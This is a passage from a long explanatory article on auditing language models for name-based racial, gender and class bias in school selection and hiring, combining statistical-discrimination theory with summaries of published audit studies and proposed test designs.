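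For yes or no decisions, the figures in the table count only pairs with different decisions. If only 6% of pairs differ, detecting a 52% to 48% split among them would take more than 80,000 pairs in total. A preference that small would change very few decisions, so a smaller test is enough for many purposes.

### Statistical discrimination

A name effect can arise even if a model has no general preference for one group. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) compares employers to a traveller who never eats at his hotel because he believes restaurants in town are usually better. He sometimes misses a better dinner, but checking every restaurant would take too much effort. Similarly, an employer with no dislike of any group might use race or sex as a substitute for information that is expensive to get.

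Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, set out the mathematics. They treat a test score as true ability plus a random error. For a school grade, the best estimate of a student's ability is then:

expected ability = r × grade + (1 − r) × group mean

Here r is the grade's reliability, the share of the variation in grades within the group that reflects real differences in ability. The group mean has no influence on the estimate when r is 1, and everyone in the group gets the same estimate, whatever their grade, when r is 0.

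Suppose r = 0.8 and two girls both have a grade of 8. Expected ability is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6.57 = 7.71 for the girl with a Spanish name and 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5.58 = 7.52 for the girl with an Arabic name. The girl with the Arabic name would need a grade of about 8.25, a quarter of a point higher, to get the same estimate as the other girl. In general, the extra grade she needs is the gap between the group means multiplied by (1 − r)/r.

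This is the same penalty as in the regression example, where c/b was −0.25. The regression can measure the penalty but can't show whether it comes from an estimate of this kind or from a dislike of the group.

A long transcript leaves less reason to use the group mean. Suppose students' general levels have a standard deviation of 1.2 and their subject grades vary around those levels with a standard deviation of 0.75. A single grade then has a reliability of 0.72, and a gap of 0.99 points between group means would justify a penalty of 0.39 points. The average of twelve grades has a reliability of 0.97, and the penalty falls to about 0.03. If a model took a quarter of a point off students with Arabic names in this pool, the difference in group means would explain little of that penalty, unless the model treated grades as a poor guide to ability in general.

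Statistical discrimination can also occur when the group means are equal. Aigner and Cain thought that tests were probably less reliable for Black applicants than for white ones. Suppose both groups have a mean of 6, but the reliability of grades, r, is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other. Students with a grade of 9 would get estimates of 8.7 and 7.8, while students with a grade of 4 would get 4.2 and 4.8. Less reliable grades therefore lower the estimates for students above the mean and raise them for students below it. Since a selective course takes only the top students, the group with less reliable grades would get fewer places.

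### Is it unfair if the averages are accurate?

Aigner and Cain defined economic discrimination as paying groups out of proportion to their average productivity, so they did not count the use of accurate group means as discrimination. If one group is less productive on average and test scores are imperfect, paying people with equal scores equally would overpay that group. But they added that the law need not follow this definition, and that paying people by expected productivity isn't necessarily good social policy.

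Many people reject the practice because it penalizes individuals for other people's results. Under Aigner and Cain's own formulas, if two girls both have a true ability of 8, their grades will average 8 over time, but the estimates will average 7.71 for the girl with a Spanish name and 7.52 for the girl with an Arabic name. The estimates are correct on average for each group, but the second girl's are lower because of her name, and she can't change her group's mean.

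The averages may also reflect earlier unfairness, such as worse schools, and using them passes that disadvantage on. Phelps himself wrote that discrimination is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical". The National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) lists statistical profiling as one of four types of discrimination. Neumark (2012) notes in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that US law also forbids employers to make assumptions about race or sex differences in characteristics they can't observe.

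The group mean adds almost nothing to a transcript with a dozen grades. The best argument for using the group mean is that ignoring useful information leads to more mistakes, which also harm people, but that argument is weak when the mean adds so little. It also requires the mean to be correct. Aigner and Cain expected competition to drive out employers with false beliefs, but a language model's associations may come from text about entirely different people, and a school might never discover the error.

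In the selection test, any penalty between students with equal grades is a departure from the task, even if the group means are accurate.

### When the pool itself teaches the link

A grade gap that the designer builds into the records can create the association that the test is supposed to detect. A model that reads 50 transcripts with Spanish names and 50 lower-graded transcripts with Arabic names has plenty of evidence in the prompt linking Arabic names to lower grades. If it then penalizes a strong student with an Arabic name, the cause could be an association from its training or from the transcripts it has just read.

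Running three versions of the pool can separate these explanations. One version has no grade gap, one gives students with Arabic names the lower grades, and one gives them the higher grades. This design follows from the formula for statistical discrimination, not from a published experiment. The table shows the name effect, in grade points, that different causes would produce for Arabic names.

| Cause of the name effect | No gap | Arabic names lower | Arabic names higher |
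|---|---|---|---|
| None (grades only) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Association from training | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Group means in the pool | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Both | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0 |

The last row shows why one pool isn't enough. A tester who used only the reversed gap would find no name effect, even though two influences of a quarter of a point each were present.

If the influences of training and the pool add together, the average of the results with the gap and with the reversed gap is the part due to training, and half the difference between them is the part due to the pool. In the last row, the average is −0.25 and half the difference is 0.25. The version without a gap checks this assumption, because its result should equal the average. If it doesn't, the model may respond more strongly to a gap that fits a stereotype than to one that contradicts it.

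The tester can use the same 100 records in all three versions and change only the names. Exchanging all the Spanish and Arabic names reverses the grade gap between the groups. Exchanging half of them, chosen at random within each group, removes the gap apart from chance differences. The grade-only selector picks the same ten records in each version, so differences in difficulty can't affect the comparison. Within each version, the tester measures the name effect with the regression or by changing one name at a time. Changing one name hardly affects the group means, whereas exchanging all of them changes the relationship between names and grades that the model can learn from the pool.

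Varying the size of the gap gives another check. With r = 0.8, the penalty should be about 0.12 points for a gap of half a point and 0.5 points for a gap of two points. If the penalty stays the same, that would suggest that the model isn't using the means in the pool.

A tester can also adapt a paired test by first showing the model 40 transcripts from earlier students, with or without a gap, and then asking it to choose between two new students with equal grades. Only the earlier transcripts differ between versions, so any change in the choice beyond random variation must come from them.

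### Unequal spread in what the grades leave out

Heckman and Siegelman raised a more difficult objection to correspondence experiments in 1993. Suppose an employer sees two equally good résumés from applicants in different groups, and believes the groups are equal on average in everything the résumés leave out. If the employer also believes these hidden qualities vary more in one group, the applicants can still have different chances of an interview.

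When both résumés are weak, an applicant needs exceptional hidden qualities to be worth interviewing, and these are more common in the group with the larger spread. When both are strong, only very poor hidden qualities would rule an applicant out, and these are also more common in that group. The group with the larger spread therefore has an advantage when résumés are weak and a disadvantage when they are strong.

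Heckman illustrates this with variances of 2.25 and 1, or standard deviations of 1.5 and 1. If the résumés put both applicants one point below the employer's threshold, 25% of the first group and 16% of the second would qualify. At one point above it, the figures would be 75% and 84%. A study would therefore appear to show bias against the second group if it used only weak résumés, and against the first if it used only strong ones.

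The objection applies to a language model if the request gives it reason to consider more than the grades. A request for the students most likely to succeed on a course does this, but a request for those with the highest averages doesn't. Even with the first request, a properly run name swap shows that the name changed the choice. But the tester can't assume that the effect would have the same size, or even the same direction, at another grade.

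Neumark responds by varying the applicants' qualifications and measuring how much they help each group. If hidden qualities vary more in one group, résumés predict less well which of its members will meet the standard, so better qualifications raise their chances more slowly. Assuming that a qualification is really worth the same in both groups, the researcher can use the difference in these effects to estimate the difference in how much hidden qualities vary, and then separate that from a general penalty against one group.

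Suppose a student with a Spanish name has a 50% chance of selection at a grade of 8, and a student with an Arabic name has the same chance at 8.5. In each group, the chance rises with the grade along a cumulative normal curve, with a standard deviation of 1 point for Spanish names and 1.25 points for Arabic names.

| Grade of both students | Chance with a Spanish name | Chance with an Arabic name |
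|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 8 | 50% | 34% |
| 9 | 84% | 66% |

A paired test in which everyone had a grade of 6 would show no difference, while the same test with a grade of 5 would show a slight advantage for Arabic names. By testing several grade levels, the tester could estimate both the half-point penalty and the difference in spread.

Neumark applied his method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés, which varied in quality, as the method requires. In a standard analysis, the callback rate was about 3 percentage points lower for Black-named applicants. After he separated out the effect of spread, the general penalty was between 5.4 and 8.6 points, depending on the version of the analysis. Larger spread had given Black-named applicants an advantage of 2.8 to 6.2 points, which hid part of the penalty. He estimated that the spread was 15% to 37% larger for Black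 applicants, but none of these differences was statistically significant. His results are therefore weak evidence that the original result understated discrimination.

Neumark also argues that the general penalty matters more outside the experiment, because it would apply to real applicants of every quality, whereas the effect of spread depends on which résumés the researcher happened to send. This is less reassuring for a selective course, where the real applicants near the cutoff are all strong and a student can still lose a place because of an assumption about spread.

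The method's main weakness is that it assumes employers value qualifications equally in both groups. An employer might discount degrees held by Black applicants out of prejudice, and this would look like a larger spread in the calculation. Neumark accepts that he can't rule this out, but having several qualifications allows a partial check. If spread is the only reason for the difference, the effect of every qualification should shrink by the same proportion.

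A transcript with twelve subjects suits this check well. If each grade counts for about 80% as much with an Arabic name as with a Spanish one, a difference in spread is a possible explanation. If mathematics counts for half as much with the Arabic name and the other subjects count equally with both, the model probably treats mathematics grades differently depending on the name.

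## What models choose when the grades are equal

The published experiment closest to a school selection test is reported in *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025). A researcher at the National Board of Medical Examiners asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which of two students with the same total score should win a mathematics award.

### A mathematics award for two equal students

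Each prompt was written from a teacher's point of view and stated that the award depended only on a test. The test had 20 multiple-choice questions from a national assessment of US fourth-graders, and the prompt listed every question with both students' answers and marks. Only the students' first names indicated race. Five names were typical of Black women (such as Latoya and Lakisha) and five were typical of white women (such as Mary and Susan). In early trials that stated the students' race, GPT-3.5 was more likely to comment that race was irrelevant and less likely to choose a student.

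The two students in each pair had the same number of correct answers, either 5, 10, 15 or 20. The researcher drew at random which questions each student got right, so the answer sheets could differ in ways that might affect a model's choice, except at 20, where both were perfect. Each total had 125 pairs of answer sheets. Each pair appeared in four prompts, which covered every combination of name and position, so each model received 2,000 prompts.

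| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the student with a Black name | 1,061 | 291 |
| Chose the student with a white name | 535 | 276 |
| Made no choice | 404 | 1,433 |
| Share for Black names among clear choices | 66.5% | 51.3% |
| Share if each non-choice counts as half a win | 63.2% | 50.4% |

GPT-3.5's preference was far too strong to be due to chance. GPT-4's result was consistent with no preference, but it made only 567 choices, so its true share could be between about 47% and 55%. When both students had perfect scores, GPT-4 declined to choose in all 500 cases, which seems right. GPT-3.5 chose a student 266 times, usually the one with the Black name.

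The researcher then asked GPT-3.5 to explain its choices. In more than 90% of cases, it withdrew its choice and answered that it couldn't pick one student. Some of the other answers made no sense, such as one stating that Mary deserved the award because her total of 10 was higher than Latonya's total of 10. The kind of explanation didn't depend detectably on which student had won, so the explanations do little to explain why GPT-3.5 favoured Black names.

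The researcher tentatively suggests that GPT-3.5 may have been overcorrecting for a known bias, or that it may have treated an equal score as a sign of greater ability in a student who had probably faced more obstacles. On these 20 questions, the expected scores were 12.7 for white students and 10.0 for Black students. A model that used group averages in the way Aigner and Cain describe would have favoured the white student, so that kind of statistical discrimination can't explain the result.

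The names are a weakness because they came from mortgage applications and so are adults' names. Linda and Susan, for example, are unusual names for nine-year-olds. The results are also dated, since GPT-4 is from 2023 and GPT-3.5 has been retired.

### Altered applications for teaching jobs

Experiments on hiring have tested many more models. In 2024, Gaebler and colleagues gave eight models altered versions of 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. The models rated women moderately higher than men with the same application. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, although the gaps were smaller for the two Mistral models.

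Gaebler and colleagues checked several other explanations using GPT-3.5. The Texas district was racially diverse, so the pattern might have reflected an assumption that the district wanted a diverse staff. They replaced it with a mostly white district in West Virginia and found a similar pattern. The pattern also persisted when they reworded the request, left out the interview transcripts, or told the model to follow federal guidance against discrimination.

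The published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), reaches the same conclusion. In the *Supplemental Material* by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, which covers eleven models, the differences in ratings led to differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates. These hiring differences were largest when only the highest-rated applicants were hired, which is the situation most like a selective course. Differences between individual names within a group were small, so one or two unusual names probably didn't cause the result.

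Mixtral 8x7B failed to give a usable rating about 26% of the time. This happened 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for white ones, so dropping those answers could distort its results.

### Fourteen models and a change of direction

In June 2026, Gao and colleagues compared fourteen models released over three years. They showed each model one profile at a time with a real job posting and asked it to answer yes or no on calling the candidate. Each model judged 24,024 name swaps for race, and thirteen of them judged 48,048 for gender. The table shows the gap in callback rates, in percentage points, for eight of the models.

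| Model | Release | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | None detected | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
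| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 1.04 for Black names | 0.63 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | None detected | None detected |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured white names or men. Of the thirteen newer models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results did not hold after correction for the number of models. Ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women.

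These gaps are small, and the same model often favored a group's names in some pairs and disfavored them in others. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest race gap, gave different answers to the two versions of a profile in about 15% of pairs. It favored the Black name in 60% of those pairs and the white name in 40%.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal across generations of models, but the older generation consists of a single model. They also suggest that models first reproduced the bias in their training text, then favoured minorities, and are now becoming neutral. In the race comparison they use to trace this progression, OpenAI's three models fit it, but other companies' models fit less well. For example, GLM-5.1, the newest model in the study, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names.

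Their argument that a common cause moved the race and gender gaps together also depends on GPT-3.5. Across the thirteen models with both results, the correlation between the gaps is about 0.3, but it falls to about −0.1 without GPT-3.5. Among the newer models, a stronger preference for Black names didn't go with a stronger preference for women.

### Salaries for matched résumés

In November 2026, Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men, but they asked the models for salary estimates. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral each estimated a salary for every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, average estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

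Every version of a résumé had the same work history, education and skills, but the candidate might be described as "decisive" if a man and "empathetic" if a woman. In 300 of the résumés, Keita and colleagues varied these descriptions separately from the line with the name, title and pronouns. In the ordinary recruiter role, a man's name line raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% for three of the four models still available. For GPT-4o-mini, it lowered the estimate by 0.4%, which could be chance, so much of that model's $899 gap between male and female versions may have come from words like "decisive". In the senior role, only Llama gave a clearly higher estimate for a man's name line.

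Differences by race were less consistent. In the ordinary recruiter role, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were statistically significant for GPT-3.5, and none were for Llama. Asian versions of the résumés ranked highest on average, and white and Native American versions ranked lowest. But when Keita and colleagues asked models to identify the candidate's group, the models recognised only 8% of the white versions, so the ranking may partly reflect how clearly a résumé signalled any minority group.

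### Three names and four universities

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how much a candidate's name and university each affected models' scores. They gave 30 scenarios, including graduate scholarships, research jobs and business loans, to Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which scored candidates from 0 to 10. The first of three experiments used 1,440 requests and varied the name and university while keeping the credentials the same.

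Omar Al-Hassan averaged 7.63, Juan Carlos Rodriguez 7.61 and John Smith 7.54. None of these differences was statistically significant. Candidates from MIT scored 0.30 points higher than those from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.42.

That comparison mixes prestige with country, so the second experiment added a prestigious Mexican university and a little-known American one. Prestige added 0.19 points and a US location added 0.13. For scholarships alone, neither effect was statistically significant. The third experiment varied the journal the candidate had published in. Publishing in *Nature* instead of an obscure journal added 1.94 points, compared with 0.34 for attending MIT instead of Guayaquil.

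Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that training has removed measurable discrimination by name but not by prestige. Their claim about names is too strong. They used one name per group, and the interval for the difference between the Arabic and English names runs from −0.02 to 0.20, so it includes a gap two-thirds the size of the one between MIT and Guayaquil. Their results still give a good reason to put the same school on every synthetic transcript. If one group's transcripts came from better-known schools, a tester could easily mistake the effect of the school for the effect of the name.

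### Why the directions disagree

Four of these studies used GPT-3.5, and it didn't favour the same people in all of them.

| Study | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Who did better with an equal record |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics award | Choose one of two students | Students with Black names, by about 2 to 1 |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a teaching application from 1 to 5 | Women and minority applicants, moderately |
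| Gao and colleagues | Say yes or no to one candidate | White names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9 |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Men, by 1.0% to 1.4% |

The salary result is the easiest to explain because a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, and the same may be true of advice. Young and Matthews cite a study in which models gave less favourable advice about people whose names are associated with women and racial minorities, and the least favourable advice about those whose names are associated with Black women.

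The results of the mathematics award test and Gao and colleagues' audit are harder to reconcile. When GPT-3.5 gave different answers to two versions of a profile in the audit, it favored the white name 68% of the time, but in the award test it favored the Black name in 66.5% of clear choices. The formats may be part of the reason. GPT-3.5 said yes to 91% of the audit's profiles, so a name could matter only for candidates it was close to rejecting, whereas in the award test it compared two students directly.

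The studies may also have used different versions of GPT-3.5. Gao and colleagues list a release from May 2023, while Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024. If the preference changed between those versions, the reversal happened earlier than a comparison of GPT-3.5 with newer models suggests. Nobody seems to have tested this by running both versions on the same records.

Newer models favour women and minorities in their choices and ratings more often than not. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases in six models across three tasks. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. The 22 models Rozado tested also favoured women in direct choices. But Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant difference in any of their 36 main comparisons.

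The choice can also depend on the job. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job advertisements to ask several mid-sized open models whether to call back an equally qualified man or woman. Most of the models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, switched the name and stated gender on more than 14,000 synthetic Mexican CVs and found gender gaps that differed by occupation. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed and on gendered language in the job description. Given the same transcripts, a model could therefore choose different students for an engineering course than for a nursing course.

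### Does later training overcorrect?

A base model has only learned to predict text, and any later training is called post-training. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that efforts to correct bias during post-training caused the advantage for women and minorities. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* makes a similar suggestion about another résumé experiment, but adds that developers may have overcompensated for some biases while introducing others.

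*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compares ten pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, as part of a larger study of 29 models and 177 occupations. The profiles stated each candidate's gender, race and disability outright. The post-trained models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The advantage for women equalled about one extra year of education, and the advantage for Black candidates about eight months.

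In the ten pairs, post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large. It also increased the weight on each qualification to between 3.4 and 4.5 times its original size, so relative to qualifications, the advantage for women grew by only about 10% to 50%. The base models hardly distinguished good candidates from weak ones, so much of the fivefold increase may reflect choices becoming less random rather than overcorrection.

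The base models also leaned slightly towards women and Black candidates. If post-training had overcorrected a prejudice, one would expect them to lean the other way. And a general attempt to protect disadvantaged groups should have helped disabled candidates, but the penalty against them grew. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may help the groups its data covers most. In the publicly available safety-training data for one family of models, Olmo 3, material arguing for equal treatment was 34% less common for disability than for gender and 40% less common than for race. Data from a single family can't establish that this difference explains the results.

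*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports a similar comparison of ten pairs of models, with race and gender signalled through names. The main shift in bias it reports is against older applicants, whom post-trained models were 3.6% less likely to call back. This shift appeared in eight of the ten pairs. Simple overcorrection does not easily explain it, since age is also a well-known ground for discrimination.

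The explicit labels that Wang and colleagues used may also have strengthened the preferences they found. In Young and Matthews' pain ratings, only explicit labels produced clear advantages for Black patients.

Post-training can also make a model write about women more often without removing its stereotypes. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), models wrote about workers whose gender the prompt didn't state. After the first stage of post-training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.3 times the base model's, and after the last stage they were 3.1 times the base model's. The models still had stereotypes about which jobs women do.

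Post-training probably contributes to the lean towards women and Black candidates. It is much less clear that developers' efforts to reduce bias are the cause, or that newer models have a single preference that would carry over to school records. A model might also give more credit for the same score to a student from a disadvantaged group, as the researcher behind the mathematics award suggested. Wang and colleagues found a pattern like this: the same general skills helped women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than they helped others. Comparing two students with equal grades can't show whether this is happening, because the tester would need to see how the preference changes as grades rise.

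### How much is the preference worth?

Most of these experiments, like other tests with equal records, can't show whether a name would outweigh a difference in grades. The mathematics award test, for example, didn't include a pair in which the student with the white name had 11 correct answers and the student with the Black name had 10.

GPT-3.5's preference of about 2 to 1 is consistent with different answers to that question. If the log-odds of choosing a student rise by a fixed amount for each extra correct answer, the preference for Black names is worth ln(1,061/535), or about 0.68, in log-odds. If one more correct answer added only 0.2, the name would be worth about 3.4 questions, and a student with a white name who was one question ahead would be chosen only 38% of the time. If one more correct answer added 3, the name would be worth less than a quarter of a question, and the same student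 would be chosen 91% of the time. In both cases, the model would show the same 2 to 1 preference when the scores are equal.

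## What models choose when the grades differ

In the mathematics award test, GPT-3.5's preference for Black names could have been strong enough to outweigh several correct answers or too weak to outweigh even one. To find out, a tester has to vary both the qualifications and the demographic cues in the same experiment, so that some candidates with the less favoured cue have the better record.

### Three possible outcomes

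Suppose a model chooses between a student with a Spanish name and a student with an Arabic name, then chooses again after the tester swaps the names. The table shows what would happen under three simple patterns of behaviour.

| Pattern | Equal grades | Unequal grades |
|---|---|---|
| Grades decide | Neither name has an advantage | The better record wins both times |
| Names break ties | The favoured name wins both times | The better record wins both times |
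| Names override grades | The favoured name wins both times | The favoured name wins both times |

Whether a name breaks ties or overrides grades depends on how far apart the grades are. A name worth a quarter of a grade point overrides a gap of 0.1 points, but it only breaks ties in a test where unequal grades differ by at least half a point. A claim that names override grades therefore needs to state the size of the gap. Showing that grades alone decide is harder than showing either of these effects, because the tester has to find no name preference in pairs with equal or unequal grades, and use enough pairs to rule out a small one.

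### Race and family background in admissions

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment at Anthropic that used real students' entrance exam scores (LSAT) and undergraduate grade averages (GPA), taken from a 1990s survey of about 27,000 US law students. The researchers wrote a request from a law professor with few places in a class, asking whether to admit a particular student. The request stated the student's race, sex, LSAT score and GPA. The researchers measured how the model's probability of answering "yes" changed when they switched the race between Black and white.

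A model with 52 billion parameters was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit a student described as Black when given the plain request. It was about 5 points more likely to admit the Black student when the professor also asked for a decision in no way based on race or gender. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, went from 3 points against Black students with the plain request to 7 points in their favour when it also reasoned about fairness first. With the fairness instruction, the largest model moved from 15 points against Black students early in its training on human feedback to 10 points in their favour at the end.

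So telling some models to ignore race made them use it in the opposite direction. But Ganguli and colleagues averaged the effect of race over all students and didn't report how much the LSAT score or GPA changed the answer. A 10-point shift would equal a small difference in exam scores if the model followed the scores closely, and a very large one if it hardly used them. They also note that their measure would miss a model that gave more weight to whichever of the two scores favoured one group.

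Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, came closer to using a pool with a grade gap. They generated 30,000 college applicants by drawing a family income for each and then making the other details depend on it. They used US admissions data to set the correlation with income at about 0.4 for SAT scores and 0.15 for GPA, so poorer applicants had weaker records on average. The profiles had no names but listed signs of family background, including whether the applicant qualified for an application fee waiver and would be in the first generation of their family to attend college.

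Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played an admissions officer at 60 real US colleges and answered "admit" or "reject" for one applicant at a time. Llama rejected almost everyone. For the other three models, Nghiem and colleagues estimated how much each feature multiplied the odds of admission. They divided applicants into fifths by academic performance, using an index that gave about 64% of the weight to GPA and SAT scores combined and the rest to extracurricular activities.

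With these odds ratios, the effect of family background can be expressed in units of performance, just as a name effect can be expressed in grade points. With Qwen, moving up one performance quintile multiplied the odds by 2.45, and being a first-generation applicant multiplied them by 10.3. Being a first-generation applicant therefore had the same effect as moving up ln(10.3)/ln(2.45), or about 2.6, quintiles.

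| Model | College's acceptance rate stated? | Value of a fee waiver, in fifths | Value of first-generation status, in fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | No | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Gemma | Yes | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Mistral | No | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Mistral | Yes | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen | No | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen | Yes | 0.4 | 1.9 |

These are large effects. When the request didn't state the acceptance rate, Qwen was more likely to admit a first-generation applicant from the second-lowest fifth than an otherwise similar applicant from the second-highest fifth whose parents had been to college. The true preference may be slightly larger, because disadvantaged applicants probably have somewhat weaker records than others within the same fifth.

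This is the clearest case of overriding in any of these experiments, but it may not be a mistake. Many US colleges practise holistic review, in which officers consider an applicant's circumstances along with grades, and nothing in the request ruled that out. In a test that requires models to select the students with the highest grades, choosing a student with lower grades would be a mistake.

The less direct cues had much weaker effects. The profiles also gave a ZIP code, from which a model would have to guess the neighbourhood's income. Moving an applicant from the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods to the richest helped them at most as much as raising their performance by about 0.3 of a fifth. A name is more like a ZIP code than a fee waiver, since the model has to infer what it means.

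When the models had to give a short explanation with each decision, first-generation status multiplied the odds by less for all three, and Nghiem and colleagues conclude that explanations generally weakened the effects of family background. But for Mistral and Qwen, the effect of performance also shrank. Measured in fifths, the value of first-generation status rose from 1.6 to 2.8 for Mistral and from 2.6 to 2.7 for Qwen, but fell from 0.6 to 0.3 for Gemma. The value of a fee waiver rose for all three. Explanations therefore mostly made academic performance count for less relative to background, though this is easy to miss when looking at each odds ratio separately.

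### Does more academic detail weaken a label?

A model that knows little about a student has more reason to rely on the student's group. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this by having six models act as school counsellors. They wrote 900 descriptions of students and presented each one with "a student" and with 14 labels, such as "low-income student", that specified race and gender, social class or immigrant background. The models gave 243,000 answers, on a scale from 1 to 4, to questions about topics such as college plans and honours courses.

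The descriptions had nine levels of detail. The shortest gave only the label. Others added vague praise or criticism, and the most concrete gave figures, such as a GPA of 2.8 and 88% attendance. Some combined strong figures with criticism or weak figures with praise.

With only a label, the answers about life after graduation were 0.59 points lower for low-income students than for the unlabelled student, and 0.39 points higher for affluent students. Across all groups, answers differed from those for the unlabelled student, in either direction, by an average of 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete figures. For social class, the average difference fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 with average grades and attendance. For race, it fell from 0.15 to 0.06.

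Part of such a drop could come from the scale's upper limit. A student with a GPA of 3.8 may get the top score whatever the label, so a positive label can't raise it. That doesn't explain the drop for students with average figures, whose scores could still move in either direction.

The comparison with an unlabelled student is a bigger problem. When the description was vague and negative, nearly every labelled group scored higher than that student. The study would count this as bias even if all 14 labels raised the score equally and no group had an advantage over another. The figures therefore don't show how much of the threefold drop came from smaller differences between groups.

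More detail also didn't always reduce the differences between labelled and unlabelled students. DeepSeek Reasoner still scored labelled students a mean of 0.29 points higher when it had average figures. When models were asked whether a student's problems came from lack of effort or outside circumstances, the answers for immigrant students were 0.25 points less sympathetic than for the unlabelled student with a vague, positive description, but 0.30 points more sympathetic with average figures.

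The formula for statistical discrimination predicts the overall drop, because the weight on the group mean falls as information about the individual improves. But *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites an earlier benchmark, JobFair, in which gender bias hardly changed when researchers modified the content of the résumés. A constant preference of this kind would not go away with a longer transcript.

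The counselling study can detect a label's effect at a fixed level of detail. It doesn't show whether the label outweighs a difference in grades, because Adamczyk and colleagues don't report how much a higher GPA raised the same scores. It also used only explicit labels, so it gives no direct evidence about names.

### Can models recognise the better résumé?

If a model often misses a real difference in qualifications, a weak preference for some names can affect its choices more often. Castleman and colleagues tested this by creating résumés that met every requirement in a job advertisement. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. The better résumé in each pair had all the other's qualifications and more, so the right choice was usually clear. The models could also decline to choose.

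The table shows how often six of the nine models picked the better résumé. The ranges cover two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart | Share of errors that picked the weaker résumé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 7% |
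| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 65% |

Most models erred by declining to choose. Across all sizes of difference, GPT-5 picked the weaker résumé in less than 1% of pairs, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 18%.

Some of the errors were also reasonable. In one pair, seven of eight models didn't prefer a candidate with a Harvard computer science degree to one who listed no education. But the job advertisement accepted equivalent practical experience instead of a degree, so the candidates could have been equally suitable. In another pair, the only difference was a phrase about curiosity and passion for technology. It is easier to tell which candidate is better when one has a grade of 85 and the other has 84.

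In these pairs, the two candidates had the same demographic cues. Castleman and colleagues also tested 1,159 unequal pairs in which the cues differed. When names were the cue, the model failed to prefer the better candidate 39% of the time if the weaker candidate was a white man, 42% if she was a white woman, 44% if he was a Black man and 46% if she was a Black woman.

These rates are surprisingly high, given that the nine models failed to pick the better candidate in only about 16% of the pairs with matching cues. Castleman and colleagues don't explain the jump, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the rates. The gap of 7 percentage points between white men and Black women could mean that the models sometimes overlooked a missing qualification because of the candidate's name. It could also mean that they called a draw more often when the weaker candidate was a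 Black woman, because the measure counts a draw and a wrong choice as the same error.

Castleman and colleagues suggest that training against bias may have led demographic signals to override relevant qualifications. Their main evidence is that several models favoured women and Black candidates when both candidates in a pair were equally qualified, which is evidence of how the models break ties. To support the claim about overriding qualifications, they would need to report how often the weaker candidate won in unequal pairs, with each pair tested again after swapping the names.

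### Names and qualifications on the same scale

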